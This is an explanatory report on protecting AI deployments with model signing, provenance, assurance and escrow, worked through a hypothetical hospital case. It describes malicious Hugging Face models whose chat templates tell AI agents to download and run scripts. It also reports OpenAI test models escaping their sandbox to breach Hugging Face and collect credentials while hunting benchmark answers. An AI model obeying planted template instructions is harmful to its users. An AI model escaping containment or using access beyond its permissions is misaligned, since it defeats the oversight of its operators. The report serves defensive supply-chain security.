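# Signed Model Releases, Independent Assurance and Escrow as Safeguards Against Tampered AI Components and Vendor Failure

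## AI components and the ways they can be tampered with or lost

Signed releases, independent assurance and escrow help protect organisations that run AI systems built from other people's parts. A signed release lets a customer check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Independent assurance is an examination by someone who neither made nor sells the product, and it ends in a stated degree of confidence. Under an escrow agreement, a neutral third party holds a supplier's materials, such as source code or a trained model, and releases them to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or another agreed event occurs. The customer also needs a fallback, which is a model, supplier or manual procedure that takes over when the main system has to stop. Software buyers used all of these long before today's AI. They fit AI models only partly, mostly because nobody can read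 a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code.

### The parts of a deployed system

A hypothetical hospital's radiology department receives more referrals than it can handle at once. Doctors write each referral in ordinary prose ("new headache, weak left arm since this morning"), and a language model classifies it as urgent, soon or routine. Radiology staff handle the referrals in that order. The hospital runs the model on its own server so that patients' details stay in the building. The model is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. If the model classifies a suspected stroke as routine, the patient may wait days for a scan they needed within the hour.

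People talk about "the model" as though it were one thing. In practice the hospital depends on several components:

| Component | Its job |
|---|---|
| Weights | The billions of numbers that training produced, and that turn the text of a referral into a category |
| Tokenizer | Cuts the text into the numbered fragments on which the model works |
| Chat template | A small program that wraps each referral in the surrounding instructions before the model reads it |
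| Configuration | Settings such as the model's dimensions and the longest input it accepts |
| Adapter | An optional small set of extra weights, here perhaps one that fits the model to the hospital's own referral forms |
| Libraries | The software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic, such as the open-source program llama.cpp |
| Hosted model | A model that runs on a supplier's machines and answers over the network; the hospital has none in its main system, but many organisations use nothing else |

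Model weights are numbers, but the file that stores them can also contain code. Pickle, the default format for weights in the PyTorch library, can include code that runs as soon as someone loads the file, as Hugging Face explains in *Pickle Scanning*. Newer formats such as safetensors store the numbers without code.

Government cyber agencies draw the boundary even wider. In March 2026, agencies from eight countries issued joint guidance, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ) published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). It covers risks to training data and hardware as well as to models, software and outside services. The agencies advise organisations to keep an AI bill of materials, an inventory of all these parts. This inventory matters because the hospital can hardly check a component it doesn't know it has.

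### From the producer to the hospital

The developer trains the model and publishes it with 16 bits for each parameter, so a model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. Quantization stores the parameters at lower precision. At four bits each, they take up roughly 4 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary graphics card, but the model loses some accuracy. The developer often leaves this step to others. A volunteer or a small company downloads the original, quantizes it, packs the result into a GGUF file (the format that llama.cpp reads, which holds the weights, tokenizer, template and settings together) and uploads it under their own account.

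The upload usually goes to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* reports that in January 2026 the site held over 180,000 quantized models, of which about 88% were in GGUF form and many were redistributed by third parties. An engineer at the hospital searches for the model's name, picks one of the copies, downloads it and puts it on the server.

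In supply-chain terms, the developer is the producer, Hugging Face is the distributor and the hospital is the consumer. The volunteer who quantized the model is also a producer, because quantizing it created a new file. Any signature the developer put on the original does not cover that file. The model therefore passes through at least two parties, the volunteer and Hugging Face, before the hospital uses it with patients, and the hospital may well have no contract with either.

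### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short fingerprint of fixed length. The common one, SHA-256, always gives 256 bits, which programs display as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by one byte, begins 185f8db3. Changing a single bit anywhere in a 4-gigabyte model likewise produces a fingerprint with no visible relation to the original. Nobody has published a practical way to build a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one.

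This gives the hospital a simple check. The producer announces that the genuine file's hash begins with 2cf24dba. The engineer computes the hash of the file that arrived, finds that it begins with 185f8db3, and refuses to install the file.

The check has an obvious hole. If the producer posts the hash on the same web page as the file, then an attacker who can replace the file can replace the hash too, and everything matches again. A digital signature closes that hole. The producer creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one secret and hands out the public one, and then computes

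signature = Sign(private key, hash of file)

The hospital, for its part, computes

Verify(public key, hash of file, signature)

and gets either true or false. An attacker can work out the hash of "Hello" as easily as anyone else, but cannot produce a signature for it, because that takes the private key. The old signature, which the producer made for "hello", fails when the engineer tests it against the new file.

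The hospital also needs to know whose public key it is. It learns this from a certificate, a short document in which a certificate authority, an organisation that the hospital's computers already trust, states that the key belongs to a named party and signs that statement with its own key. The hospital then has the signer's name and an assurance that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but no information about whether the file is any good.

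### Five things that can go wrong

A genuine release can be altered on its way to the consumer. Whoever controls the distributor's servers could replace the file after the producer uploads it. An intruder broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an autonomous AI agent system that entered through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread across several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence that the intruder had touched public models. This is reassuring, but it is the company's own finding, published within days while it was still assessing the damage. Signing protects against a replaced file because a consumer who verifies the producer's signature need not trust the distributor, as long as the producer didn't keep the private key on the distributor's servers.

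A file may also come from someone other than the producer. In May 2026 an account named Open-OSS uploaded a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter to Hugging Face. The upload repeated the real model's description almost word for word and included a script that downloaded password-stealing malware onto Windows machines. It reached the site's trending list and over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, as HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Nobody had altered OpenAI's own release, but people downloaded the fake instead. Signing helps against such fakes if the consumer checks that the signature belongs to the intended producer, not just that the file is signed.

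Signing gives much less protection when an attacker hijacks the producer's build system, the machines that turn code and training runs into a finished release. The attacker makes the harmful change before the producer signs, so the signature is authentic and every check passes. NCSC NZ notes that hashes and signatures on datasets show only that the data matches what the source published, and don't detect anything that happened before publication. The safeguard against a hijacked build is provenance, a signed record of the inputs and steps that produced the release, which a consumer can compare with the inputs and steps they expected.

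A component can be harmful on the day of its release even if the producer's systems are sound. The producer may have planted a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The fault may also be accidental. For example, a quantized model might handle referrals for children badly, and the person who quantized it never tested any. Independent assurance is meant to catch these faults, since only examining the component itself could reveal them.

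Last, the hospital can lose a component without any tampering if the supplier goes out of business, deletes the repository or switches off a hosted model. A local copy of the weights keeps running, but repairs and new versions stop. Escrow and fallback arrangements are the safeguards against losing a supplier.

### How common malicious models are

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models. By the next day, the five had 2,428 downloads in total. The word "victims" in the title is too strong, as the article more or less concedes, because the site counts downloads, not people, and nobody knows how many machines the malware reached. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows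 Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives a later count of 2,807 downloads and notes that Hugging Face has since disabled all five models.

Five in 3.27 million repositories is about one in 655,000. But all five held GGUF models, the kind the hospital wants, and according to Faisal only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. Among those, the rate is about one in 45,000.

Two accounts published the malicious models. One, Mir2k, uploaded two models with a Windows remote-control program appended after the weights, where llama.cpp and similar software never read. For the first few days, a review of the chat templates would have found nothing wrong. On 26 November, the account rewrote them so that the model would begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted that command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, would unpack and start the hidden program. The other account, timdedid, published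 three models whose templates contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script whenever a user's message included the words "What is".

The low number offers limited reassurance because Malspark searched only for instructions planted in chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the scan covered 572,184 templates, which the software parsed as text without running them. Such a scan cannot find a backdoor in a model's weights, because backdoored weights look like any others and Malspark did not prompt any of the models. It would also miss a model that sorts referrals badly, a repository whose harm lies in accompanying Python code, and a repository that the site had already taken down. The count of five is best read as a minimum for two techniques on one day.

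Attackers used other tricks that autumn. Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that 31 repositories posing as small Qwen2 models ran hostile Python code and drew over 32,000 downloads. An AI agent published fake models that stole credentials, though with no known victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Another campaign used 3,501 pages on the site to advertise fake game cheats that led to malware, as reported in The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026).

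The site's own defences caught only some of this. Hugging Face scans repositories for malware each time someone commits a change (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). But *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the documentation limits the scan to files under 2 gigabytes, which would exclude the hospital's 4-gigabyte model. The scanners that examined the fake Qwen2 repositories checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, so by Antipov's account they missed what the Python code was doing.

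One in 45,000 is also not a reliable measure of the hospital's own risk because engineers choose repositories that look popular rather than choosing at random, and attackers know this. The fake Privacy Filter alone had some eighty times as many downloads as Malspark's five put together. Popularity is also easy to fake. The Hacker News reports that the accounts behind the game-cheat pages traded around 340,000 GitHub stars among themselves to make days-old repositories look established.

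Signatures alone would not have stopped Mir2k, because a malicious uploader can sign their own upload. Creating a key pair takes seconds, and the signature would be valid because the file did come from Mir2k and had not been altered since. Something similar happened with the game cheats, where one of the fake download pages displayed a hash that matched the malware. Matching hashes can also help identify malicious files. Cornelißen compared the hash of a model on Ollama, another site that distributes models, with the one Malspark had published for a timdedid file. They were identical, so the malicious file was still available there on 29 November, with 173 downloads. A valid signature is therefore useful to the hospital only if the engineer decided beforehand whose signatures to accept and had some reason to trust what those people put in their files.

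## How a model release is signed and verified

A model release is usually a folder of files, so the producer must decide what the signature covers before signing it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a common format for signing models. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry body that maintains shared security tools. The format's developers included engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. OMS works with any kind of model file, and a free program called model-signing both signs releases and checks their signatures.

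### From a folder of files to one signature

Suppose the developer of the hospital's model signs the original release. The program starts by computing a hash of every file in the folder: the weights, the tokenizer, the chat template, the configuration and anything else. Weight files can be very large, so the program can cut them into chunks, hash several chunks at once and then hash the list of results:

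file hash = H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

Here H is the hash function, C₁ to Cₙ are the chunks, and ‖ joins one result to the end of another. A change to any chunk still changes the final hash. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes an implementation that uses 1-gigabyte chunks by default.

The program then writes the manifest, which lists each file's name beside its hash in a fixed order and layout. The layout must be fixed because two lists with the same content but different spacing would have different hashes, so a signature made for one would fail on the other.

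Next, the program encodes the manifest as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard format for machine-readable statements about software, with one field for the subject and another, the predicate, for the signer's claims about it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends OMS partly because a producer can later add further claims to the statement, such as a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and test results.

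The program puts the statement in an envelope that uses the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) format. The envelope holds the statement, a label for its type, and a signature. The program computes the signature over both the label and the statement, using the producer's private key. Because the signature covers the label, nobody can pass the statement off as another type of document.

Finally, the program attaches what anyone needs to check the signature, such as the signer's certificate, and saves the result as one small file called the bundle. The bundle is detached, meaning it is stored beside the model's files and leaves them unchanged, so the same method works for safetensors, GGUF and future formats. Another approach is to pack the whole model as a container image, the type of package companies use to ship server software, and sign the image. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes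 Inference Serving* (2026) points out that a consumer can verify the model this way only if someone has repackaged it first.

One signature over the whole manifest ties the files together as a set. If the developer signed each file separately, the consumer would have to fetch and check a signature for every file. Worse, those checks would not detect a mix of files from different releases. Suppose the developer publishes version 1 of the model and later publishes version 2, with retrained weights and a rewritten chat template. An attacker or a careless mirror site could combine the new weights with the old template. Every file would pass its check because the developer signed each one, yet the developer never released that combination and may never have tested it. CoSAI calls this integrity drift.

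The manifest still lists a separate hash for each file, so a user can verify some files without downloading the rest. For example, a repository may offer the same weights both as safetensors and in the riskier pickle format. A hospital that downloads only the safetensors files can check those against the manifest.

### Checking a release of three files

A toy release shows how the check works. It has three text files, each only a few characters long, and anyone with a SHA-256 program can reproduce the hashes:

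| File | Contents | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| weights.txt | 123 | a665a459 |
| template.txt | hello | 2cf24dba |
| settings.txt | 0 | 5feceb66 |

The producer signs a manifest of these three lines. In settings.txt, the 0 makes the model always give its most probable answer. Before the release reaches the hospital, someone changes the 0 to a 1, which lets the model pick at random among likely answers. The model might now mark the same referral as urgent on one run and routine on the next.

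The hospital's program first reads the signer's identity from the bundle and compares it with the hospital's policy, a list of the signers whose models it accepts. The identity is on the list, so the program checks the signature on the envelope with the signer's public key. That check also passes, because the attacker didn't change the manifest. The program then computes the hashes of the three files that arrived and gets a665a459, 2cf24dba and 6b86b273. The manifest lists 5feceb66 for the last file, so the program rejects the whole release.

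A more careful attacker would also edit the manifest so that it lists 6b86b273. The hashes would then match, but the signature check would fail because the producer's signature no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker signed the edited manifest with their own key, the signature would be valid, but the signer wouldn't be on the hospital's list. To get past all the checks, the attacker would need the producer's private key or control of the producer's login.

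Verification fails if a signed file has changed at all, even harmlessly. Correcting a spelling mistake in a signed instruction file causes the same failure as replacing the weights. Honest users can therefore cause a failure by accident. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells people to make sure they haven't added, removed or modified any files before they run the check, and its command skips the housekeeping files that the download tool git leaves in the folder.

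### Keys, certificates and keyless signing

OMS leaves the choice of key to the producer. With a bare key pair, the simplest option, the producer publishes the public key and the consumer needs a reliable way to confirm that it is the right one. Companies more often use certificates. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how to check a model from NGC, the company's model catalogue. The user installs the model-signing program, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs one command, which prints "Verification succeeded" if the check passes.

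NVIDIA's instructions, however, tell the user to download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together without a first-time user noticing. Users can guard against this by downloading the certificate once, confirming it through another channel, and keeping that copy for all later checks.

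With bare keys and ordinary certificates, the producer also has to guard a private key for years. Keyless signing still uses a key, but the producer needs it for only a few minutes. The usual service is Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, and Meiklejohn and colleagues describe how it works.

The producer's program creates a fresh key pair. The producer logs in with an existing account, such as one with Google or Microsoft, and the login service issues a token that confirms who they are. The program sends Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, the token, the public key, and a short signature proving that it holds the matching private key. Fulcio issues a certificate that binds the public key to the account and typically expires after ten minutes. The program signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds an entry and returns a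 proof that the entry is in the log, after which the producer can discard the private key.

A hospital that downloads the model a year later can still verify it, even though the signing certificate lasts only ten minutes. The log entry is timestamped, so the hospital's program can confirm that the certificate was valid when the producer signed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* states that users can verify a model at any time after its certificate has expired.

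The proof from Rekor relies on a structure called a Merkle tree. The log hashes its entries, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, the root. With four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the calculation is

root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, Rekor supplies h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). Anyone who has the third entry can compute h₃, combine it with those two values and check whether the result equals the root. The proof stays short as the log grows, with about twenty hashes for a million entries. The bundle includes the proof, so the hospital can do the whole check offline.

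A thief who has taken over the producer's account can still sign a malicious model, but must leave a public entry in the log, which the producer can notice. Certificate Transparency, the public record of website certificates, works on the same principle. The industry created it after attackers broke into the certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011. Both systems provide a warning only if someone monitors the log.

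In keyless signing, the hospital's policy specifies an account instead of a key. IBM's command for the Granite models includes both the account, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and IBM's own login service, which should have confirmed the account. The service matters as much as the account because a carelessly run service elsewhere might let a stranger register under the same name.

In the interviews reported in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), people who sign software professionally mentioned ease of use more often than any other advantage of Sigstore. One contrasted it with PGP, an older signing system in which signers still have to work out how to get their public key to everyone who needs it.

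### What a signer can claim

A signature binds an identity to a statement, and the statement can be about more than file hashes. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim.

In an integrity claim, a named identity attests that a model has a particular hash. The toy release contained only this kind of claim. In a provenance claim, the named identity also attests that a certain process produced the model from certain inputs. For the hospital's compressed model, the claim might read "I made this file from the developer's release with the following hash, using this version of llama.cpp at four bits." A property claim is about the model itself, such as its score on a test. For example, a testing company could sign a statement that the model with a given hash put 94% of a set of sample referrals in the right category.

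A signature doesn't make any of these claims true. The volunteer who compressed the model could sign a false description of how they did it, and the testing company could have made up the 94%. CoSAI deals with this by having consumers decide whom to trust before they read a claim, and withdraw that trust from anyone whose claims turn out to be false. This is reasonable for a supplier with a reputation to lose, but it does little to protect consumers from false claims signed by a newly opened account.

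The paper also describes three levels of maturity. At the first (basic artifact integrity), the producer signs the model as a sealed package. At the second (signature chaining and lineage), the signature on a derived model points back to the signed models it came from, so the hospital could trace its compressed file to the developer's original and check the developer's signature on that. At the third (structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration), producers attach detailed claims that software can read, and consumers enforce their rules automatically. For example, the hospital's server might refuse any model that lacks a signed test result from an approved assessor.

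OMS mostly serves the first level so far. As of September 2025, CoSAI said the model-signing project aimed to support signed provenance claims in future releases. The SLSA framework already defines such claims for ordinary software. A signature can clear a producer of blame for tampering that happened after the release, but if the fault was already in the model, the signature is good evidence that the producer shipped it. CoSAI therefore overstates the protection when it writes that signed releases make producers immune to claims of negligence if a model fails.

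### Why the distributor need not be trusted

The producer can sign the manifest before the release leaves its machines, so a distributor who tampers with the release has no advantage over the attacker in the toy example. CoSAI concludes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor changing a model. This conclusion holds for consumers who run the check and got the signer's key or identity from a source other than the distributor.

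The hospital can therefore download the model from any mirror. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) observes that a file signed through Sigstore has the same signature whichever site hosts it, and that the log records who signed the file but not who distributed it. The paper treats this as a gap because a company may want proof that a package came through its own approved site, but it is mostly a convenience for a hospital that only wants the developer's genuine file.

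A distributor can still do some harm by refusing to supply the model or by handing out an old release with a known fault. The old release passes every check because the producer signed it, so the hospital also has to confirm that it has the version it asked for.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test of the principle. The intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models escaped their test environment and went looking for the answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym, in a campaign from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

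Hugging Face first reported that the intruders had collected credentials and reached a limited set of internal datasets. Its longer technical report followed on 27 July. According to the summary in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the intruders also got into a few source-code repositories and obtained both read and write access. Hugging Face found no unauthorised code changes and no altered packages among those it had shipped. The intruders could therefore change some things on the site's systems, but as far as anyone has found, they did not alter the models.

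Consumers have to take Hugging Face's word for this unless they have the developer's signature, which would let them recompute the hashes and confirm within seconds that their own copy was genuine, however thorough the investigation was. If a hospital with no signature had recorded its file's hash before 9 July, a fresh download with the same hash would still show that nobody had changed that file in between.

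All this depends on keeping the signing key or login out of the distributor's reach, and some designs give that up for convenience. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, in which the site signs each model automatically during the upload. The signature carries the uploader's Kaggle identity, which Kaggle confirms to Sigstore. Producers don't have to do anything, but an intruder with full control of the site could obtain a certificate in any uploader's name and sign whatever they wanted. Only the log entry would reveal the forgery.

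Ordinary software sites face the same trade-off. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that when a site signs uploads, the signature protects against a tampered mirror, but a release uploaded with a stolen password or token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

### How many producers sign

For a long time, almost nobody signed models. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, copied 63,182 model repositories from Hugging Face in August 2022 and found signed commits (recorded changes to a repository) in 132, or 0.21%. Only two of the organisations whose identity Hugging Face had verified had signed any commits.

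*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) appears to have the latest count across Hugging Face, covering 2023. Of 2.02 million commits that year, about 1,240 were signed, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits. Jiang and colleagues used a different unit, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show a decline. The 2023 figures also predate OMS.

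Signed commits also protect consumers less well than an OMS bundle would. They cover individual changes, and a repository can mix signed changes with unsigned ones. At the time of the study, Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, and it declined the researchers' request for them. Consumers could only look at the badge on the website, so they had to trust the distributor.

Experience with other kinds of software suggests that requiring signatures would raise the numbers. Maven Central, the main site for Java packages, has required them since 2005, and 97.1% of the files published there in 2023 were signed. Docker Hub, a site for container images, offered a dedicated signing tool but left its use optional, and only 1.0% of its releases that year were signed. All of Docker Hub's signatures were valid, compared with 72.9% of Maven Central's. Signing fell on PyPI, the main site for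 Python packages, after the site played the feature down in 2018. Schorlemmer and colleagues saw no rise in signing after well-publicised attacks or new government standards. A comparison of four sites can't fully separate the effect of a rule from other differences between them, but if the pattern carries over to models, uptake will depend mainly on whether Hugging Face requires signatures or makes them automatic.

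Some large producers have started signing models on their own. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC. The catalogue includes models that other companies developed, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and NVIDIA's signature on that model shows that NVIDIA published the file, not that Meta signed it. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing setups. OpenSSF describes the Kaggle work as a prototype, so that work doesn't show how many models on the site are signed.

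A signature also protects against tampering only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) reports that producers do sign models, but that enforcement is still manual when servers download them, so an engineer has to remember to run the verification command.

### The argument for signing now

Meiklejohn and colleagues made the fullest case for changing this in a position paper for ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They compare a model to ordinary software, where the training data corresponds to the libraries a program depends on, training to the build, and the trained model to the finished product. Software engineers know many ways to attack each stage and have built defences against them. Open models face similar attacks but have few of these defences, and consumers have to trust what a producer writes on a model card.

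As evidence of the danger, the paper cites over a hundred cases of malware on Hugging Face and accounts that impersonated well-known organisations. Researchers had also found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site, some of which could have let a stranger upload files in somebody else's name. According to the paper, technical measures are unlikely to prevent all such attacks, since many rely on fooling people. The paper instead proposes using signatures and a public log to make misbehaviour detectable.

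The paper also discusses three possible objections to signing, which are that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools change too fast for any standard to settle, and that signing such big files would take too much computing time. Its measurements address the last objection. On a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory, hashing and signing Llama-3.1-8B, whose repository takes up about 30 gigabytes, took 1.48 seconds. The largest model tested, Llama-3.1-405B at about 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes because the files no longer fitted in memory and had to be read from disk. Hashing took nearly all of the time. Signing added about half a second, and checking a signature took about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing.

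The shorter times make the method look slightly faster than it is, because the server could read much of the data from memory. A hospital computer with a drive that reads half a gigabyte per second would need about eight seconds for the 4-gigabyte model. That is still negligible for a check that the hospital runs once per download, or even each time the server starts.

Building signing into the sites that host models, rather than into the fast-changing training software, is a plausible answer to the worry about unstable tools. Kaggle's experiment followed the same idea, but this approach brings back some of the dependence on the distributor.

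The paper makes a weaker case that signing is urgent. Signing is best at detecting when someone has replaced a genuine model on the distributor's servers, but the paper cites no recorded case of that attack and argues from how easy it would be. Most of the attacks it lists, like most of those on Hugging Face in the autumn of 2026, involved people who uploaded malicious files under their own accounts or under lookalike names. Signatures help against these uploads only if consumers insist on particular signers. Much of the published case for model signing also comes from the people who build the tools. Maruseac, for example, co-wrote the position paper, chairs the OpenSSF group behind OMS and was an editor of the CoSAI paper.

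Still, the swap looks less hypothetical than it did in 2025, because intruders obtained write permissions at the largest distributor in the July breach. The check takes seconds, so it is worth running even if the attack is rare. The hospital has a more basic problem, because the file it wants is a compressed copy from a volunteer who, judging by the counts from 2022 and 2023, probably hasn't signed it.

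## Stolen keys, stolen identities and weakened cryptography

A valid signature proves that someone used the producer's key or login, but that person may have stolen it. A malicious model signed by a thief would pass every check the hospital runs. The damage depends on what the thief took and how quickly the producer and its consumers can make it useless.

### What a thief gains

| Stolen item | What the thief can do | How long it works |
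|---|---|---|
| Long-term signing key | Sign any file in the producer's name, on the thief's own computer | Until consumers stop accepting the key, possibly years |
| Login token for keyless signing | Get a certificate in the producer's name and sign with it | Usually minutes for the token, then about ten minutes for the certificate |
| Publishing token | Upload a release to a distributor under the producer's account | Until the producer or distributor cancels it, or it expires |

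A long-term key is the worst of these to lose because a thief only copies it, so the producer may not notice the theft. To put a file on the distributor's site with the producer's own signature, the thief needs both the signing key and a publishing token. Build systems often hold both, so a thief who breaks into one may get everything needed.

That may have happened on 5 December 2026 to HashiCorp, which makes software for running servers and storing passwords. Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk* describes how two of the company's automated accounts pushed malicious branches to 12 code repositories. Credentials leaked from at least six of them, apparently including release keys and access to the company's signing service. However, HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-64* (2026), published two days later, reports that the company was still assessing whether intruders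 had reached its signing credentials and had found no evidence of compromised releases. Until HashiCorp replaces any stolen keys and customers stop accepting the old ones, its signature is weaker evidence than usual that a new release is genuine.

### The LiteLLM release of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call more than a hundred language-model services through one interface. The hospital might use it to send referrals to a hosted model when its own server is down. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later.

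Schaumann (2026) told a security mailing list, in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, that LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 both contained code to steal credentials and install a backdoor. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, found that 1.82.8 also included a file that Python runs automatically whenever it starts. The malware could therefore run even if nobody used LiteLLM. It also tried to spread through clusters of servers.

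LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner in the project's build process that attackers had compromised earlier. Halting Problems' *LiteLLM Python SDK PyPI Hijacking & Cascading Trust Failure*, which credits research by Datadog, adds that the attackers took a long-lived PyPI publishing token from the build pipeline. They didn't need to change LiteLLM's public source code. VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials* reports that researchers found no malicious code there, so a customer who reviewed the source would not have detected the attack.

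The maintainers put the exposure at about 40 minutes, after which PyPI blocked downloads. Integrity360's *when security scanners become the weapon* instead puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48, over an hour after the first upload, and PyPI's block at 13:38, about three hours after that upload. A customer checking old installation records should use the longer period, because searching two extra hours of records takes little effort and missing an infected machine could do serious harm.

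Anyone who installed or ran either version may have had the credentials on that machine stolen. Users of the official LiteLLM Proxy Docker image were not affected because its build pins dependencies to exact versions instead of installing the newest ones. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* (2026) report that the maintainers checked the last 20 versions and found no sign of compromise, and that an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed that work. The maintainers also published SHA-256 hashes of the releases they had audited.

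During the attack, the project's own channels were unreliable. Hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the malware, and someone using the owner's account closed it as "not planned". A hospital that checked only that discussion could have concluded that the malware report was a false alarm.

### Credentials that expire

Producers can avoid keeping a long-lived token that could be stolen by using trusted publishing, which PyPI and several other sites offer. The distributor gives the producer's build workflow a new, short-lived credential for each release, so a copied credential soon stops working. Nesbitt points out that anyone who controls the workflow can still publish.

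Attestations, which are signed statements about who published a file, can also reveal the use of a stolen token. When attackers compromised Ultralytics, a maker of computer-vision software, in December 2024, they uploaded one batch of malicious releases with a leaked token. Those releases had no attestations, so investigators could distinguish them from an earlier batch published through the project's own workflow. A consumer could have rejected the later batch automatically, but only with a rule that refused releases without an attestation.

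Short-lived credentials also depend on the identity behind them staying with the same owner. npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, linked some packages to a GitHub repository's name instead of its permanent ID number. Anyone who registered an abandoned name could publish to the packages still linked to it, without stealing a password or token. More than 1,500 packages were exposed, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026). GitHub has since shipped fixes. The hospital's list of accepted signers has the same weakness if it includes an email address whose domain could lapse, because the domain's next owner could receive that address's mail and take over the account.

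Expiry protects a consumer only if the verification software enforces it. OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) describes a flaw, rated low severity, in sigstore-go, a library for checking Sigstore signatures. Before version 1.2.1, it didn't compare the time of signing with the expiry date of certain long-term keys, so a thief with an expired key could still produce signatures that the library accepted. Corgea's *Sigstore Java has a vulnerability with bundle verification of integratedTime* describes a related fault in version 2.0.0 of Sigstore's Java library, which let a thief who had copied a temporary signing key reuse its old certificate.

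### The certificate that never stopped working

A more serious flaw in Sigstore became public on 3 December 2026. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes how an attacker with one stolen login token could forge signatures indefinitely. The company found the flaw with an automated system that uses AI models to probe software, and engineers confirm the findings.

The flaw involved Ed25519, a common signature method based on an elliptic curve. A public key in this method is a point A on the curve, and a signature is a pair of values, R and S, 64 bytes in all. The verifier accepts the signature on a message M if

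S·B = R + H(R ‖ A ‖ M)·A

where B is a fixed point that everyone uses and H is a hash function. The message affects the result only through the last term. Curves also have an identity point, which behaves like zero in addition, and Sigstore accepted it as a public key. If A is the identity point, the last term is zero for every message, leaving

S·B = R

An attacker can satisfy this once, for example with S = 0 and R equal to the identity point. The same 64 bytes are then a valid signature on any file.

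That alone should have stopped working when the ten-minute certificate expired. Sigstore checks the time of signing using either an entry in its log or a timestamp, which is a timestamp authority's signed statement that certain data existed at a certain time. The timestamp covers the signature, and the signature normally covers the file, so together they show that the file existed by then. In this attack, the thief uses the stolen token to get a certificate for the identity-point key and has the 64-byte signature timestamped before the certificate expires. A year later, the thief attaches the same certificate, signature and timestamp to a new malicious model. The verifier finds a valid signature with a timestamp inside the ten-minute window and accepts the model.

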